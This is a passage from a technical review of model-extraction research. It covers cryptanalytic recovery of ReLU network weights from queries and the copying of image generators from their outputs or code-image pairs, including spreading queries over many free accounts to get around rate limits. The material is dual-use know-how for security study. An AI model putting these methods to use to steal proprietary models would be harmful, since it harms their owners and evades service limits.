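The attacker still has to find the sign of the weights and bias. Since $\max(t,0)=t+\max(-t,0)$, a neuron with weights $(-3,-4)$ and bias 5 would produce the same change of slope in the same place. The two neurons differ only by the linear term $t$, which other neurons could supply in a bigger network. Here the attacker can tell the sign from which side of the change has flat output. With many neurons, the slopes of the others hide the flat side, and finding the sign becomes a separate, harder problem.

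### Peeling off the layers

The standard attack on deeper networks goes back to Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov in 2020. As Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Navigating the Deep*, it watches one output $f$ and measures a second difference at each critical point $x$:

$$\frac{f(x+\epsilon\Delta)+f(x-\epsilon\Delta)-2f(x)}{\epsilon}=c\,\bigl|\,a\cdot(\Gamma\Delta)\bigr|.$$

Here $\Delta$ is a direction in the input space, $\epsilon$ is a small step, $a$ is the weight vector of the switching neuron, $\Gamma$ is the linear map that the earlier layers compute around $x$, and $c$ is an unknown constant. The terms that are linear around $x$ cancel, so only the switching neuron's contribution remains.

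No layer precedes a first-layer neuron, so $\Gamma$ drops out. Probing each input separately gives the relative sizes of the weights, and probing two inputs together shows whether their weights have the same sign. The result is the neuron's signature, which is its weight vector up to an unknown factor that may be negative.

For a deeper layer, the attacker can compute $\Gamma$ from the layers already recovered. But if a neuron in the previous layer is off at $x$, it outputs zero, so the attacker can't recover the weight attached to it from that point. One critical point may give $(a_1,a_2,0,a_4,0)$ and another a multiple of $(a_1,a_2,0,0,a_5)$. If the ratio of the first two entries is the same in both vectors, the attacker concludes that they belong to the same neuron and merges them. Real attacks collect thousands of critical points and group them this way.

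Canales-Martínez and colleagues introduced the "neuron wiggle" in 2024 to determine each neuron's sign. The attacker starts at a critical point and picks a small input change that moves the target neuron's sum as much as possible. Applying the change in one direction switches the neuron on and lets its signal reach the output, while the ReLU blocks the signal in the opposite direction. The direction with the larger effect on the output is therefore probably the "on" side. Other neurons also affect the output, which can distort the comparison, so the attacker repeats it at many critical points and takes a vote.

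Once the attacker has determined the signs, they know the layer and can treat the remaining layers as a smaller network. The final layer is linear, and the stored queries are enough to solve for it.

As in any query attack, the order of the neurons and their positive scale factors stay unknown, but the attacker does not need them to copy the model. The attacker extracts the second layer using their own version of the first, so the second layer's weights already match that version's order and compensate for its scale factors. No later layer can compensate for the output layer, so fitting that layer makes the whole copy match the target. Some neurons may also never change between on and off for any input the service accepts. Those that are always off do not affect the output, and those that are always on act as a linear function that the rest of the copy absorbs.

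### From three hidden layers to eight

Liu and colleagues report that the 2020 attack extracted a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. No network in the 2020 paper had more than three hidden layers. The attack's sign search could take time exponential in the number of neurons, a problem the neuron wiggle was meant to fix. Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested the wiggle on a 1.2-million-parameter network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and recovered nearly every sign, but they assumed the signatures were already known. In 2024, Foerster and colleagues ran the whole attack on a network with eight layers of just 16 neurons each. After 36 hours, they had recovered 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer.

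Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two causes. First, if only two neurons in a layer are active at a critical point, everything computed after that layer varies in at most two dimensions, so the attacker cannot separate the weights of three active neurons later in the network. On a network with layers of eight neurons, only about 6% of the fourth layer's critical points gave a system with a unique solution. Combining the partial solutions from pairs of points made at least 90% of the points usable. The second cause was critical points that belong to deeper layers. These can be consistent enough with one another to be mistaken for a neuron in the layer under attack, so the team developed several tests to discard them.

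With these repairs they extracted a digit classifier with 784 inputs and eight hidden layers of eight neurons, using queries alone. It took 1 hour 47 minutes and almost 300 million queries. The copy had 99.7% of the weights that can affect the output, and its outputs were within a relative error of $3\times10^{-5}$ on 75% of inputs. Most of the weights are in the first layer, but the missing 0.3% were in deeper layers, where one weight can affect the output for many inputs. One missing weight connected two neurons that were both on for 11% of inputs. But the earlier neuron was off at every critical point of the later one, so the attack did not recover the weight. On a network twice as wide, the attack stopped at the seventh layer, where it recovered only 12 of 16 signatures imprecisely.

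The eight-layer network has about 6,800 parameters. The shallow network from 2020 had about fifteen times as many, but extracting it took about a hundredth of the queries. Depth affects the number of queries much more than size does here, because the attack on each layer relies on the weights already recovered, including any errors in them.

### A network with many outputs

A classifier returns perhaps ten numbers, of which these attacks usually use one, whereas a generator returns millions. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) work out what the attacker gains by using the whole output vector.

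Their starting point is the matrix from the one-neuron example. Whenever exactly one neuron switches, whatever layer it is in, the Jacobians on the two sides differ by

$$\Delta=J_1-J_2=c\,r^{\top},$$

a matrix of rank one. For a neuron in the first layer, $r$ is its weight vector. For one in the last hidden layer, $c$ is its column of the output weights. A single output shows only one row of $\Delta$, which is enough for the direction of $r$ but says nothing about the direction of $c$.

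The other rows also help with precision. They are all multiples of $r$, so each is a separate measurement of the same direction. Suppose rounding errors turn the matrix from the example into

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}6.1&7.9\\2.9&4.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The true ratio of the two weights is 0.75. The first row of $S$ alone gives 0.772, and the second gives 0.690. Abad and colleagues take the singular value decomposition of $S$ and keep the right singular vector for the largest singular value. This vector gives the row direction of the closest rank-one matrix to $S$, and here it yields a ratio of 0.755. More than one large singular value would suggest that several neurons had switched.

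The extra Jacobian rows require no additional queries, since every query returns all the outputs. With 784 inputs, each Jacobian takes 785 queries. Recovering a neuron takes two Jacobians, or 1,570 queries, once the attacker has found its critical point. The single-output method of 2020 took 6,268. For a latent code of 512 numbers, the multi-output method would take 1,026 queries per neuron.

They tested the estimator on networks with one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons, either with random weights or trained to recognise digits. They computed both the network and the attacker's differences at three precisions. The errors below are for the trained networks. Each is the median, over trials, of the largest error in any entry of a neuron's weights and bias, after scaling both so that the weight vector has length one.

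| Estimator | 64-bit | 32-bit | 16-bit | Queries per neuron at 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single output (2020 method) | $1.1\times10^{-10}$ | $4.1\times10^{-3}$ | 0.22 | 6,268 |
| Whole Jacobian, fixed short step | $1.0\times10^{-10}$ | $8.2\times10^{-4}$ | 0.22 | 1,570 |
| Whole Jacobian, longest step that seems safe | $3.1\times10^{-15}$ | $4.9\times10^{-2}$ | 0.25 | 55,445 |
| The same, with a further correction | $1.9\times10^{-15}$ | $3.9\times10^{-2}$ | 0.30 | 201,510 |

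Every method works at 64-bit precision, but at 32 bits, using the whole Jacobian with a fixed step works best. Compared with using a single row of the same matrix, pooling the rows cut the error in the weight direction by a factor of 13 on random networks and 18 on trained ones. The two refinements make the results worse at 32 bits. They take longer steps to average out rounding error, which helps only if the whole step stays on one side of every kink, and rounding noise makes the kinks hard to detect. On the trained networks, 44% of the steps that passed the safety check had crossed a kink.

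All of these methods fail on trained networks at half precision. Only 1.1% of attempted crossings cleanly switched a single neuron, and the fixed-step method's estimates from those crossings were off by an angle of about 52 degrees. On random weights the error was about 18 degrees, which would still be too large to use the recovered layer for attacking the next.

These experiments also make the attacker's task easier, because every estimator receives a critical point that the search has already found, and with a single hidden layer no errors accumulate from earlier layers. Abad and colleagues present the method as one step of an attack and assume raw outputs. Recovering the network layer by layer from the output end as well would take more than the columns $c$, which do not determine the biases, which side of each kink is "on", or which layer a switch came from. For now, the columns therefore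 do not make a complete attack any stronger.

### Unknown architectures, convolutions and other activations

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the number and width of the layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recovers the widths along with the weights. The attacker guesses a width, starting from one, and raises it until a test succeeds. If the guess is too high, some of the supposed neurons do not exist, and the weights attached to them come out as zero when the attacker goes on to the next layer. Counting the zeros gives the true width. A quicker test uses the sign search, but it works only if no layer is wider than the one before.

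Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights, the kernel, across the picture. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) show that recovered weight vectors reveal the kernel's size and stride. Each vector is zero outside the patch of the picture that its neuron receives. The patch is the same size as the kernel, and the shift from one patch to the next is the stride. Many classifiers also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window and adds another kind of critical point, where two values tie for the maximum. Liu, Ma and colleagues report recovering the architecture of every network they tested.

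Some attacks need even less output. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) use only the predicted class, such as "cat" or "dog". They look for inputs where a tiny change could both flip the label and switch a neuron on or off. This was enough to recover the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small, classic image classifier. Because a convolutional layer applies the same kernel at every position, they could combine switches from across the image to recover the same weights.

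| Attack | Network | Queries | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 method, as given by Shen and colleagues | 40-20-10-10-1 | 0.3 million | 17 seconds | $4\times10^{-10}$ in the output |
| Shen and colleagues, widths unknown | 40-20-10-10-1 | 0.3 million | 19 seconds | $5\times10^{-10}$ in the output |
| Shen and colleagues, widths unknown | 40-50-60-10 | 5.9 million | 6 minutes | $3\times10^{-10}$ in the output |
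| Shen and colleagues, widths unknown | 784-64-64-10 | 8.4 million | 44 minutes | $1\times10^{-8}$ in the output |
| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues | 784 inputs, eight layers of 8, 1 output | 296 million | 1.8 hours | $3\times10^{-5}$ (relative), on 75% of inputs |
| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues | 3,072 inputs, eight layers of 8, 10 outputs | 933 million | 19.5 hours | $4\times10^{-4}$ (relative), on 74% of inputs |
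| Earlier raw-output attack, as given by Chen and colleagues | LeNet-5, convolutional layers | 164 million | 42 hours | $6\times10^{-9}$ in any weight |
| Chen and colleagues, labels only | LeNet-5, convolutional layers | 2.1 billion | 13 hours | $1\times10^{-11}$ in any weight |

The hyphenated numbers are layer widths, from input to output. The two convolutional layers of LeNet-5 have only 2,550 kernel weights in total.

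These attacks do not require ReLU. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small factor $\alpha$ instead of setting them to zero, so its slope still jumps at zero. This should help an attacker, because a neuron on its negative side weakens the signal instead of blocking it. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic Leaky ReLU network and none in the ReLU version. The advantage did not hold for every network and layer. Their program could read the target's gradients, hidden values and true weights at several stages, so the results are evidence about the geometry but do not demonstrate a working attack on a service.

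### The conditions an image generator would have to meet

Every step of these attacks needs a writable code. An attacker who can only read codes gets random ones, and two random codes of 512 numbers lie about 32 units apart, much too far to measure a slope on one side of a kink.

Sliders over a hidden code are an intermediate case. If a service holds the base face fixed while the user moves ten sliders, the picture is a function of ten numbers, computed by a network whose inputs are the slider values. An attacker could try to extract this network, but would learn only ten combinations of each first-layer neuron's 512 weights and would need to move the sliders in very fine steps. The papers above do not consider this case.

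The same code must also return the same picture, which rules out a StyleGAN service that draws fresh noise for every call. Averaging many calls does not solve this. If the noise has a spread of 0.01 and the attacker needs a precision of $10^{-8}$, each measurement takes $10^{12}$ calls. StyleGAN also adds the noise inside the network, so the point where a neuron switches on or off shifts slightly from call to call, and the average picture changes smoothly where a single picture would have a kink.

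Most of the numerical attacks also assume that the service computes in 64-bit arithmetic and returns every digit. An ordinary picture file has 256 levels per colour, which for values between 0.5 and 1 is about eight times coarser than half precision. The two are not fully comparable, because half precision in the experiments of Abad and colleagues also degraded the network's inner computation, while a service may compute precisely and round only at the end. The label-only attacks suggest that extraction may still be possible after such rounding. A label is much coarser than a pixel, yet an attacker who can vary the input finely enough can find the exact point where the label changes. The point at which a pixel changes from 127 to 128 might serve the same purpose. On LeNet-5, working from labels took about 13 times as many queries as working from raw outputs. None of these papers tests this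 approach on pixels, and lossy compression would make pixel values even less reliable.

The algebra holds only if the generator's layers are piecewise linear. Convolution and ReLU are, and so is normalisation that uses fixed averages from training, since it only rescales and shifts. StyleGAN's normalisation is not, so the slope changes everywhere, not just at kinks. The difference between two Jacobians then includes this gradual change as well as the change from a unit switching on or off, and no longer has rank one.

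Depth is another obstacle. StyleGAN's two networks have 26 layers in total, while the deepest network completely extracted in the work above had eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. That extraction took 300 million queries, which would take almost a year at ten pictures a second. A diffusion model's repeated denoising makes the function from starting noise to picture even deeper.

Widening layers may be the hardest obstacle to get around. Classifiers mostly narrow towards the output, while generators start from a short code and widen. The 40-50-60-10 network shows that some widening is harmless, but its 40 inputs were still enough to distinguish all the neurons likely to be on at once. A plain GAN might expand 512 numbers into a block of 4×4 positions with 512 channels, or 8,192 neurons. If half of them are on, a fully connected neuron in the next layer has 4,096 visible weights. The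 code can move in only 512 directions, so a critical point gives at most 512 independent equations for these weights and leaves at least 3,584 of them undetermined.

Combining critical points in pairs, as Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues do, fails at this scale. To be sure that two points belong to the same neuron, they require the points to share more active neurons than the undetermined weights at both points plus one. Here that means more than 7,169 shared neurons, but two points can share at most 4,096. Combining many points at once might still work, though the team avoided even groups of three because of the computing time. Convolution would help, since many positions share one kernel, but LeNet-5's kernels are tiny by comparison. Widening also makes signs harder to find. The quick methods need layers that don't widen, and the neuron wiggle depends on moving one neuron without moving the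 others much, which is difficult when thousands of neurons respond to the same 512 numbers.

Of StyleGAN's parts, the mapping network from $z$ to $w$ comes closest to meeting all these conditions. A service that accepted any $z$ and returned $w$ in full precision would expose a network with no added noise, no pixels and, if its inner layers are also 512 wide, no widening. At that width, it would have about 2.1 million parameters. Attacks on networks of roughly this shape have recovered only parts of them. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues recovered every sign in a network with eight layers of 256 neurons, but they were given the preceding weights. In a network with sixteen such layers, they attacked the fourth and found 189 candidate neurons, of which 186 were genuine. An attacker who copied the mapping network perfectly would still lack the synthesis network.

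## Experiments: copying a whole generator with and without its latent codes

An attacker who cannot recover a generator's weights can still train a second generator to imitate it. The simplest way is to collect the target's images and use them as training data. If the service also reveals or accepts latent codes, the attacker can train the copy to produce the same image as the target for each code. Researchers have tried both methods, but with different targets, image counts and measurements, so it is hard to tell from their results how much the codes help.

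### Training on the target's images alone

The main experiment with images alone dates from 2021. Hu and Pang trained a Progressive GAN and a spectral normalization GAN (SNGAN) on each of two datasets, 202,599 celebrity faces from CelebA and 126,277 photographs of churches, all shrunk to 64×64 pixels. For each of these four targets, they trained a new GAN on 50,000 images the target had generated. Since a real attacker may not know the target's architecture, they tried both types as the copy.

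| Training data | Target (its own FID to that data) | Copy | FID, copy to target (fidelity) | FID, copy to training data (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Progressive GAN (3.40) | Progressive GAN | 1.02 | 4.93 |
| Faces | Progressive GAN (3.40) | SNGAN | 4.49 | 9.29 |
| Faces | SNGAN (7.60) | Progressive GAN | 1.39 | 9.57 |
| Faces | SNGAN (7.60) | SNGAN | 5.34 | 17.32 |
| Churches | Progressive GAN (5.88) | Progressive GAN | 1.68 | 8.28 |
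| Churches | Progressive GAN (5.88) | SNGAN | 6.11 | 14.05 |
| Churches | SNGAN (12.72) | Progressive GAN | 2.21 | 14.56 |
| Churches | SNGAN (12.72) | SNGAN | 8.76 | 30.04 |

Progressive GAN made the closer copy of every target, even when the target was an SNGAN. So an attacker gains more from using a strong model than from guessing the right architecture. The best copy was 1.02 away from its target, while the target was 3.40 away from the real faces it had trained on.

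Every copy is further from the training data than its target is, and usually by more than one would expect. Take only the first term of the FID, the squared distance between average feature vectors. If $a$ is the step from the real average to the target's, and $b$ the step from the target's average to the copy's, then the copy's squared distance from the real average is

$$\lVert a+b\rVert^2=\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2+2\,a\cdot b.$$

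If the copy's errors were unrelated to the target's, the last term would be close to zero and the copy's measured distance would be about the sum of the other two. In seven of the eight rows it is larger. For the SNGAN copy of the church SNGAN, the sum is 12.72 + 8.76 = 21.48, but the measured distance is 30.04. The calculation is exact only for the averages, but it suggests that copies exaggerate their target's mistakes.

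Hu and Pang saw the same tendency when they sorted face images into 30 groups by their features. The groups most common among the real faces were more common in the target's output and more common still in the copy's, while rare groups became rarer at each step. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets have the same proportions, was 0.0041 between the real faces and the Progressive GAN target, and 0.0091 between the real faces and that target's best copy.

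More images helped, with diminishing returns for the stronger copy. For the Progressive GAN target on faces, Hu and Pang's first version reports that the Progressive GAN copy's distance to the training data fell from 4.93 with 50,000 images to 4.65 with 70,000 and 4.44 with 90,000. They describe this as saturation, but the SNGAN copy was still improving steadily over the same range, from 9.29 to 8.38 to 7.38. With only 10,000 images, its distance to both the target and the training data was above 10.

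The attack would be cheap. Hu and Pang estimated its cost using the rates of Google's image-recognition service, which charged $1.50 per thousand queries after a free first thousand. At those rates, 50,000 images would cost $73.50.

### The codes that nobody used

In the query version of this attack, the attacker draws latent codes, sends them to the target and saves the images but not the codes. The copy is an ordinary GAN that draws its own random codes. Its discriminator sees only images, so training doesn't reward the copy for matching the target's image for a particular code, and the result is a distribution copy.

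In half the rows of the table, the copy and the target have different architectures, and the copy cannot accept a code meant for the target because SNGANs take codes of 256 numbers and Progressive GANs take codes of 512. When both have the same architecture, the codes fit, but as the theory section explained, training on images alone does not make an unrestricted generator use them in the same way as the target.

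Hu and Pang also tested whether the attacker needs to know the prior. Their face target had trained on Gaussian codes. When they queried it with codes drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 instead, the copies came out marginally better:

| Copy | Codes sent to the target | FID to target | FID to training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | Gaussian | 1.02 | 4.93 |
| Progressive GAN | Uniform | 0.98 | 4.85 |
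| SNGAN | Gaussian | 4.49 | 9.29 |
| SNGAN | Uniform | 4.29 | 9.16 |

A Gaussian code of 512 numbers has a length of about 22.6 and a uniform one about 13.1, but both kinds are spread almost evenly across all directions. If the target responds mainly to a code's direction, both will produce much the same range of faces, which would explain the similar results. The test shows that an attacker can guess the prior wrongly without doing worse. It doesn't measure the value of code-image pairs, because neither version of the attack trained on them.

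### Getting closer to the training data

Some attackers may care more about matching the training data than about matching the target. More queries cannot fully achieve this, because every image the target returns contains its errors. In the first version of their paper, Hu and Pang let the attacker add some of the real training photographs. Adding 10% of them, or 20,259 faces, to 50,000 generated images lowered the Progressive GAN copy's distance to the training data to 4.54, compared with 4.65 for a similar number of extra queries. With 30%, the distance fell to 3.78, close to the target's own 3.40.

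The gain was much larger for weak models. An SNGAN copy of the SNGAN face generator improved from 17.32 to 11.04 with 10% of the photographs and to 7.89 with 30%. But 30% is about 60,800 real faces, and someone with that many could train a GAN on them without attacking another model. Comparing the result with 90,000 queries does not show how much the stolen images contributed.

The published paper assumes an attacker who has both 10% of the photographs and the target's discriminator, which developers rarely release. The attack is neat, though. For a perfect discriminator $D$, the ratio

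$$r(x)=\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)}$$

equals the density of real images at $x$ divided by the density of generated ones. So a high ratio marks a kind of image that the generator makes too rarely. The attacker starts with one image $x$, draws a new one $x'$ from the target, and switches to it with probability $\min(1,\,r(x')/r(x))$. After many such steps, the attacker keeps whatever image is current and starts again. With an exact ratio and enough steps, the images kept in this way follow the distribution of the real data.

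In practice the effect was modest. On a toy problem with 25 clusters of points, the method raised the share of generated points near a cluster from 94.15% to 95.64%. When one Progressive GAN copied another on faces, the method lowered the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the training data from 0.0091 to 0.0082, and adding the real photographs to the training lowered it to 0.0075. On churches, using the filtered images alone worsened the divergence slightly, from 0.0191 to 0.0199.

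### Stealing a StyleGAN and reusing it

Hu and Pang's largest target was a StyleGAN with an FID of 2.65, trained on just over 3 million bedroom photographs at 256×256 pixels. They trained a Progressive GAN on 50,000 of the StyleGAN's images, fewer than 2% as many as the StyleGAN itself had trained on. The copy's FID was 4.12 against the target's output and 6.97 against real bedroom photographs.

An attacker may want to generate something other than bedrooms, so the copy was also tested as a starting point for training on other rooms. With 50,000 kitchen photographs, starting from the copy gave an FID of 7.59, against 8.83 for training from scratch. With about 168,000 classroom photographs, the scores were 16.47 and 20.34. The copy had therefore learned something useful beyond bedrooms. But training from scratch is a weak baseline, because an attacker could also start from a generator that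 its developer has released for free, and these results do not show that a stolen one is better.

### The same attack on text-to-image services

By 2026, researchers studying this threat had turned to text-to-image services. *RAPID* (2026) describes an attack in which the thief sends the service many prompts and trains a substitute on the resulting prompt-image pairs. The thief wants the substitute to follow prompts as the service does and to take on its style and specialised abilities, rather than to reproduce particular images. *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (2026) uses nearly the same setup but defines success more narrowly, as whether the substitute imitates the service's visual style, which can be measured.

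A pair of prompt and image leaves out the starting noise, which is part of the input an attacker needs to copy the generator. The service may return a different picture each time for "a red bicycle", and the attacker cannot tell which noise produced which picture. The attacker learns only a distribution of images for each prompt, so this is still an attack on images alone, though the images are better labelled.

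In both papers the thief can also start from a public model instead of random weights. This makes copying cheaper, because the thief only has to learn what the service does differently. It may also affect the latent codes. If the service was fine-tuned from the same public model, the substitute could inherit roughly the same response to starting noise even though the thief never saw a code, and a style test would not detect this.

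### Training on pairs of codes and images

If the attacker keeps the codes, copying becomes the regression problem described in the theory section. In *CLUES*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2024) tried this on conditional GANs, which take a class label $y$, such as "shoe", together with the code $z$. They made the code writable, assuming that the service lets users control the random seed to reproduce their results.

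Training minimises the absolute pixel difference between the two networks' outputs and uses no discriminator. The attacker does not know the target's architecture, so the copy has fewer filters per layer.

Queyrut and colleagues mainly wanted to get around query limits, so they spread the attack over several accounts. A central server sends the current copy of the generator to every account. Each account queries the service with random labels and codes, works out how the copy's weights should change to match the returned images, and sends this gradient back. The server averages the gradients, updates the copy once and starts the next round. An account that has used up its queries keeps training on the images it has saved.

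The experiments used 1, 10 and 50 accounts on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and faces (CelebA). The table gives FID to the target's training data, averaged over several runs, for some of the budgets tested.

| Data (target's own FID) | Queries per account | 1 account | 10 accounts | 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (40.8) | 100 | 184.0 | 150.6 | 172.2 |
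| | 1,000 | 100.1 | 96.6 | 89.8 |
| | 3,000 | 53.7 | 44.5 | 55.6 |
| Clothing (36.7) | 100 | 96.2 | 97.7 | 119.0 |
| | 1,000 | 77.7 | 73.9 | 73.7 |
| | 3,000 | 61.2 | 58.4 | 62.2 |
| Faces (28.4) | 500 | 105.0 | 101.0 | 100.4 |
| | 1,000 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 98.4 |
| | 5,000 | 90.8 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

On digits, ten accounts with 3,000 queries each produced a copy within 4 points of the target. The clothing copies stayed at least 21 points behind, and the face copies about 60. Queyrut and colleagues attribute the gap to more complex images and to query budgets that were small compared with the target's training set.

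The second explanation does not fit the right-hand column. Fifty accounts with 5,000 queries each collect 250,000 pairs, more than the number of photographs in CelebA, yet their copy was no better than the one a single account made with 5,000. Something other than the number of pairs must have limited it. Training may well have been too short, since the server updates the copy once per round and the face experiments ran for 600 rounds, very few for an image generator. The pixel loss may also have hurt, because a network that has not yet learned which face belongs to a code keeps its pixel error low by drawing a blurry compromise between several faces. We can therefore conclude little from this experiment about what a patient attacker could do with 250,000 pairs.

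The scores also somewhat overstate how well an attacker would do. Queyrut and colleagues checked the copy every 100 rounds against real training images and reported its best score. An attacker without those images could not tell which round's copy to keep. Hu and Pang avoided this problem by choosing the version closest to the target's output, which any attacker can measure.

A bigger gap is the lack of an image-by-image comparison on new codes. The loss trains the copy to reproduce the target's mapping from codes to images, but the published results contain only FIDs and sample images. These show that training on code-image pairs can produce plausible digits, but not how closely the copy's digit for a given code matches the target's.

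### What several accounts gain

Ten accounts did better than one on average, mostly on digits. Averaged over the six budgets in the full results, the improvement was 14.0 points on digits, 1.4 on clothing (the paper's text gives 2.78) and 1.5 on faces. The last two are smaller than the typical variation between runs. With fifty accounts, the average gain on digits shrank to 3.5 points, and the clothing copies got worse.

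In those comparisons, the group also makes ten or fifty times as many queries as the single thief. With the total held at 1,000 queries on digits, one account reached 100.1 and ten accounts 150.6. Queyrut and colleagues explain that averaging over many accounts slows convergence when the number of rounds is fixed. This slowdown comes from their training procedure, and the thieves could avoid it by pooling their images and training in one place. However, they would then need more bandwidth and a bigger central computer, which the scheme was meant to avoid.

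The accounts get around rate limits. In 2024, Queyrut and colleagues tested what limits a thief would face by requesting images through free accounts at eight services, for up to four hours each.

| Service | Images from one free account |
|---|---|
| Replicate | 100 |
| Microsoft Designer | 400 |
| DatumBox | 1,000 a day |
| ImageFX | 1,200 a day |
| AI/ML API | 1,307 |
| Dream by Wombo | 2,109 (they stopped before any limit) |
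| Eden | 3,333 |
| This X Does Not Exist | 5,000 (they stopped before any limit) |

At 1,200 images a day, collecting the 50,000 images used in Hu and Pang's attack would take 42 days with one account or one day with 42 accounts. The limits may have changed since. They cover only the number of images, not whether any of these services lets a user choose the latent code, which the attack on pairs requires.

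In a small trial over a real network, the target answered a batch of 128 queries in about 0.4 seconds, and three thieves finished copying the clothing generator within minutes.

### Comparing the two attacks

The face results, FID scores of 4.93 for images alone and 88.8 for pairs, come from experiments that differed too much to show whether codes make the copy worse. The targets were different networks, and one attacker had 50,000 images while the other had 5,000 per account. The two teams also computed FID differently. Hu and Pang used 50,000 generated images and all the real ones, while Queyrut and colleagues used 2,048 of each. That is too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 features properly, and small samples push FID upwards.

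Queyrut and colleagues argue that pairs are the better choice because a GAN trained on the stolen images would produce only similar images, not identical ones, and because GAN training is unstable and can get stuck producing a few kinds of image. They are right about what each method aims for. Their point about instability is an empirical claim, and Hu and Pang's copies suggest that the problem is manageable. But neither team trained both kinds of copy on the same target with the same number of images.

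Such a test would be easy to design. One could save 50,000 codes and their images from a generator, train one copy on the pairs, and train another on the images alone. FID would measure how convincing each copy's images are, and giving new codes to both copies and the target would test whether they produce the same images. The copy trained without codes should almost certainly fail this second test, because it never learns which code produced which image. The open question is whether the codes also improve image quality or reduce the number of queries needed to reach a given quality.

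### Owners who copy their own models

Better evidence on what pairs can do comes from distillation, in which an owner trains a new model (the student), usually smaller or faster, to imitate an existing one (the teacher). Owners do this with diffusion models because generating an image takes many denoising steps. An ideal student would go from the noise to the finished picture in one step. But, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out, the exact map from noise to picture generally has no formula that could supply the correct answers for training. One solution is to run the teacher many times and save the results.

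*Designing Parameter and Compute Efficient Diffusion Transformers using Distillation* (2025) includes a plain example. The teacher generates a dataset of noise, class labels and images in advance, because running it during training would cost too much. The student then receives the same noise $z$ and label $c$, and the training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{LPIPS}\bigl(x,\;\hat x(z,c)\bigr).$$

Here $x$ is the teacher's image, $\hat x$ is the student's, and LPIPS is a perceptual distance that compares features from a trained network instead of raw pixels. The method differs from the *CLUES* attack only in using this distance and having the owner's permission. The loss uses no weights or gradients from the teacher, so anyone who can obtain the noise used to generate a service's images could use it.

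*Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (Koutlis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) gives indirect evidence of how well a student can learn from noise-image pairs alone. It compares its own method, which uses the teacher network throughout training, with SlimFlow (2-RF), whose student starts from random weights and sees only pairs that the teacher generated beforehand. The paper's method was better by only 0.13 to 0.80 FID, so a student with no access to the teacher's weights came close to one trained with the teacher available throughout. The paper describes methods of SlimFlow's type as training on hundreds of thousands of stored images.

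SlimFlow's pairs come from rectified flow. Ordinarily, a developer trains a flow model by drawing a line from random noise to a random photograph and teaching the network the velocity along it. Suppose the noise can be −1 or 1 and the photograph −2 or 2. A line from −1 to 2 crosses a line from 1 to −2 at zero, a third of the way along. The first line has velocity 3 there and the second has −3, so the network can learn only their average. Because of such crossings, real flow models follow curved paths in many small steps.

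Now suppose a trained teacher turns −1 into −2 and 1 into 2. The lines that join each noise input to its own image do not cross, so a student can learn them exactly and follow them in one step. From the same data, the student also learns the teacher's pairing of noise and images, which makes it a mapping copy. An attacker who had only the images could not draw these lines.

### Methods that need the teacher itself

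Many other distillation methods would not help a thief. *One-step Diffusion Models with Bregman Density Ratio Matching* (2025) divides the field into two families, which correspond to the two kinds of copy. Methods based on the teacher's differential equation train the student to follow the same path from noise to image, and so preserve the pairing between them. Distribution-based methods only require the student's images to be distributed like the teacher's. A thief would not need the codes for this, but the best-known methods compare noisy versions of the student's images with the teacher network's output on them, which no image service returns in ordinary use.

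Koutlis and colleagues sort the methods by what they require, which makes it possible to pick out those that would work from outside.

| Method | Student's starting weights | Source of training signal | Usable with codes and images only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlimFlow (2-RF) | Random | Saved noise-image pairs | Yes |
| Reflow | The teacher's | Saved noise-image pairs | Only with other starting weights |
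| DMD2 | The teacher's | The teacher's network and real images | No |
| SiD and CDMD | The teacher's | The teacher's network | No |
| DDM, their own method | Random | The teacher's network at every step | No |

The term "data-free" in this literature can mislead. *Consistent Distribution Matching for Data-Free Diffusion Distillation* (2026) introduced CDMD, which needs no photographs or saved teacher output but does need the frozen teacher itself. This is convenient for the model's owner, but a thief with the teacher would have no need to extract it.

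The starting weights matter a great deal. Koutlis and colleagues trained DMD2 (without its real images) and SiD from random weights, and neither got below an FID of 83. Their own method reached FIDs between 3.08 and 4.88. It keeps a pool of partly denoised images, uses the teacher to advance a batch of them by one step, and trains the student to predict the velocity the teacher used. Each image goes from noise to finished picture in a random number of steps, usually between 20 and 100, so the student is trained on nearly every noise level.

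On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 photographs, students trained this way at a quarter of the teacher's size beat the same network trained on real data by 0.38 FID. Students the same size as the teacher did worse than real-data training, by 0.75 FID on CIFAR-10 with class labels and by 1.92 on ImageNet at 256×256.

DDM would become an extraction attack if a service let users submit a half-finished image and returned the next step, which is the deepest of the five levels of access. The method needs only the teacher's velocities and works for any student architecture. But a typical run takes about 410 million teacher steps (400,000 rounds of 1,024 images), while methods that learn from noise-image pairs use hundreds of thousands of finished images. Pairs therefore seem cheaper for an attacker who pays per query.

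### When images alone might reveal the mapping

Flow and diffusion models have a property that weakens the distinction between the two attacks. In standard training, Koutlis and colleagues write, the model sees mixtures of an image $x$ and noise $z$,

$$x_t=\alpha_t x+\beta_t z,$$

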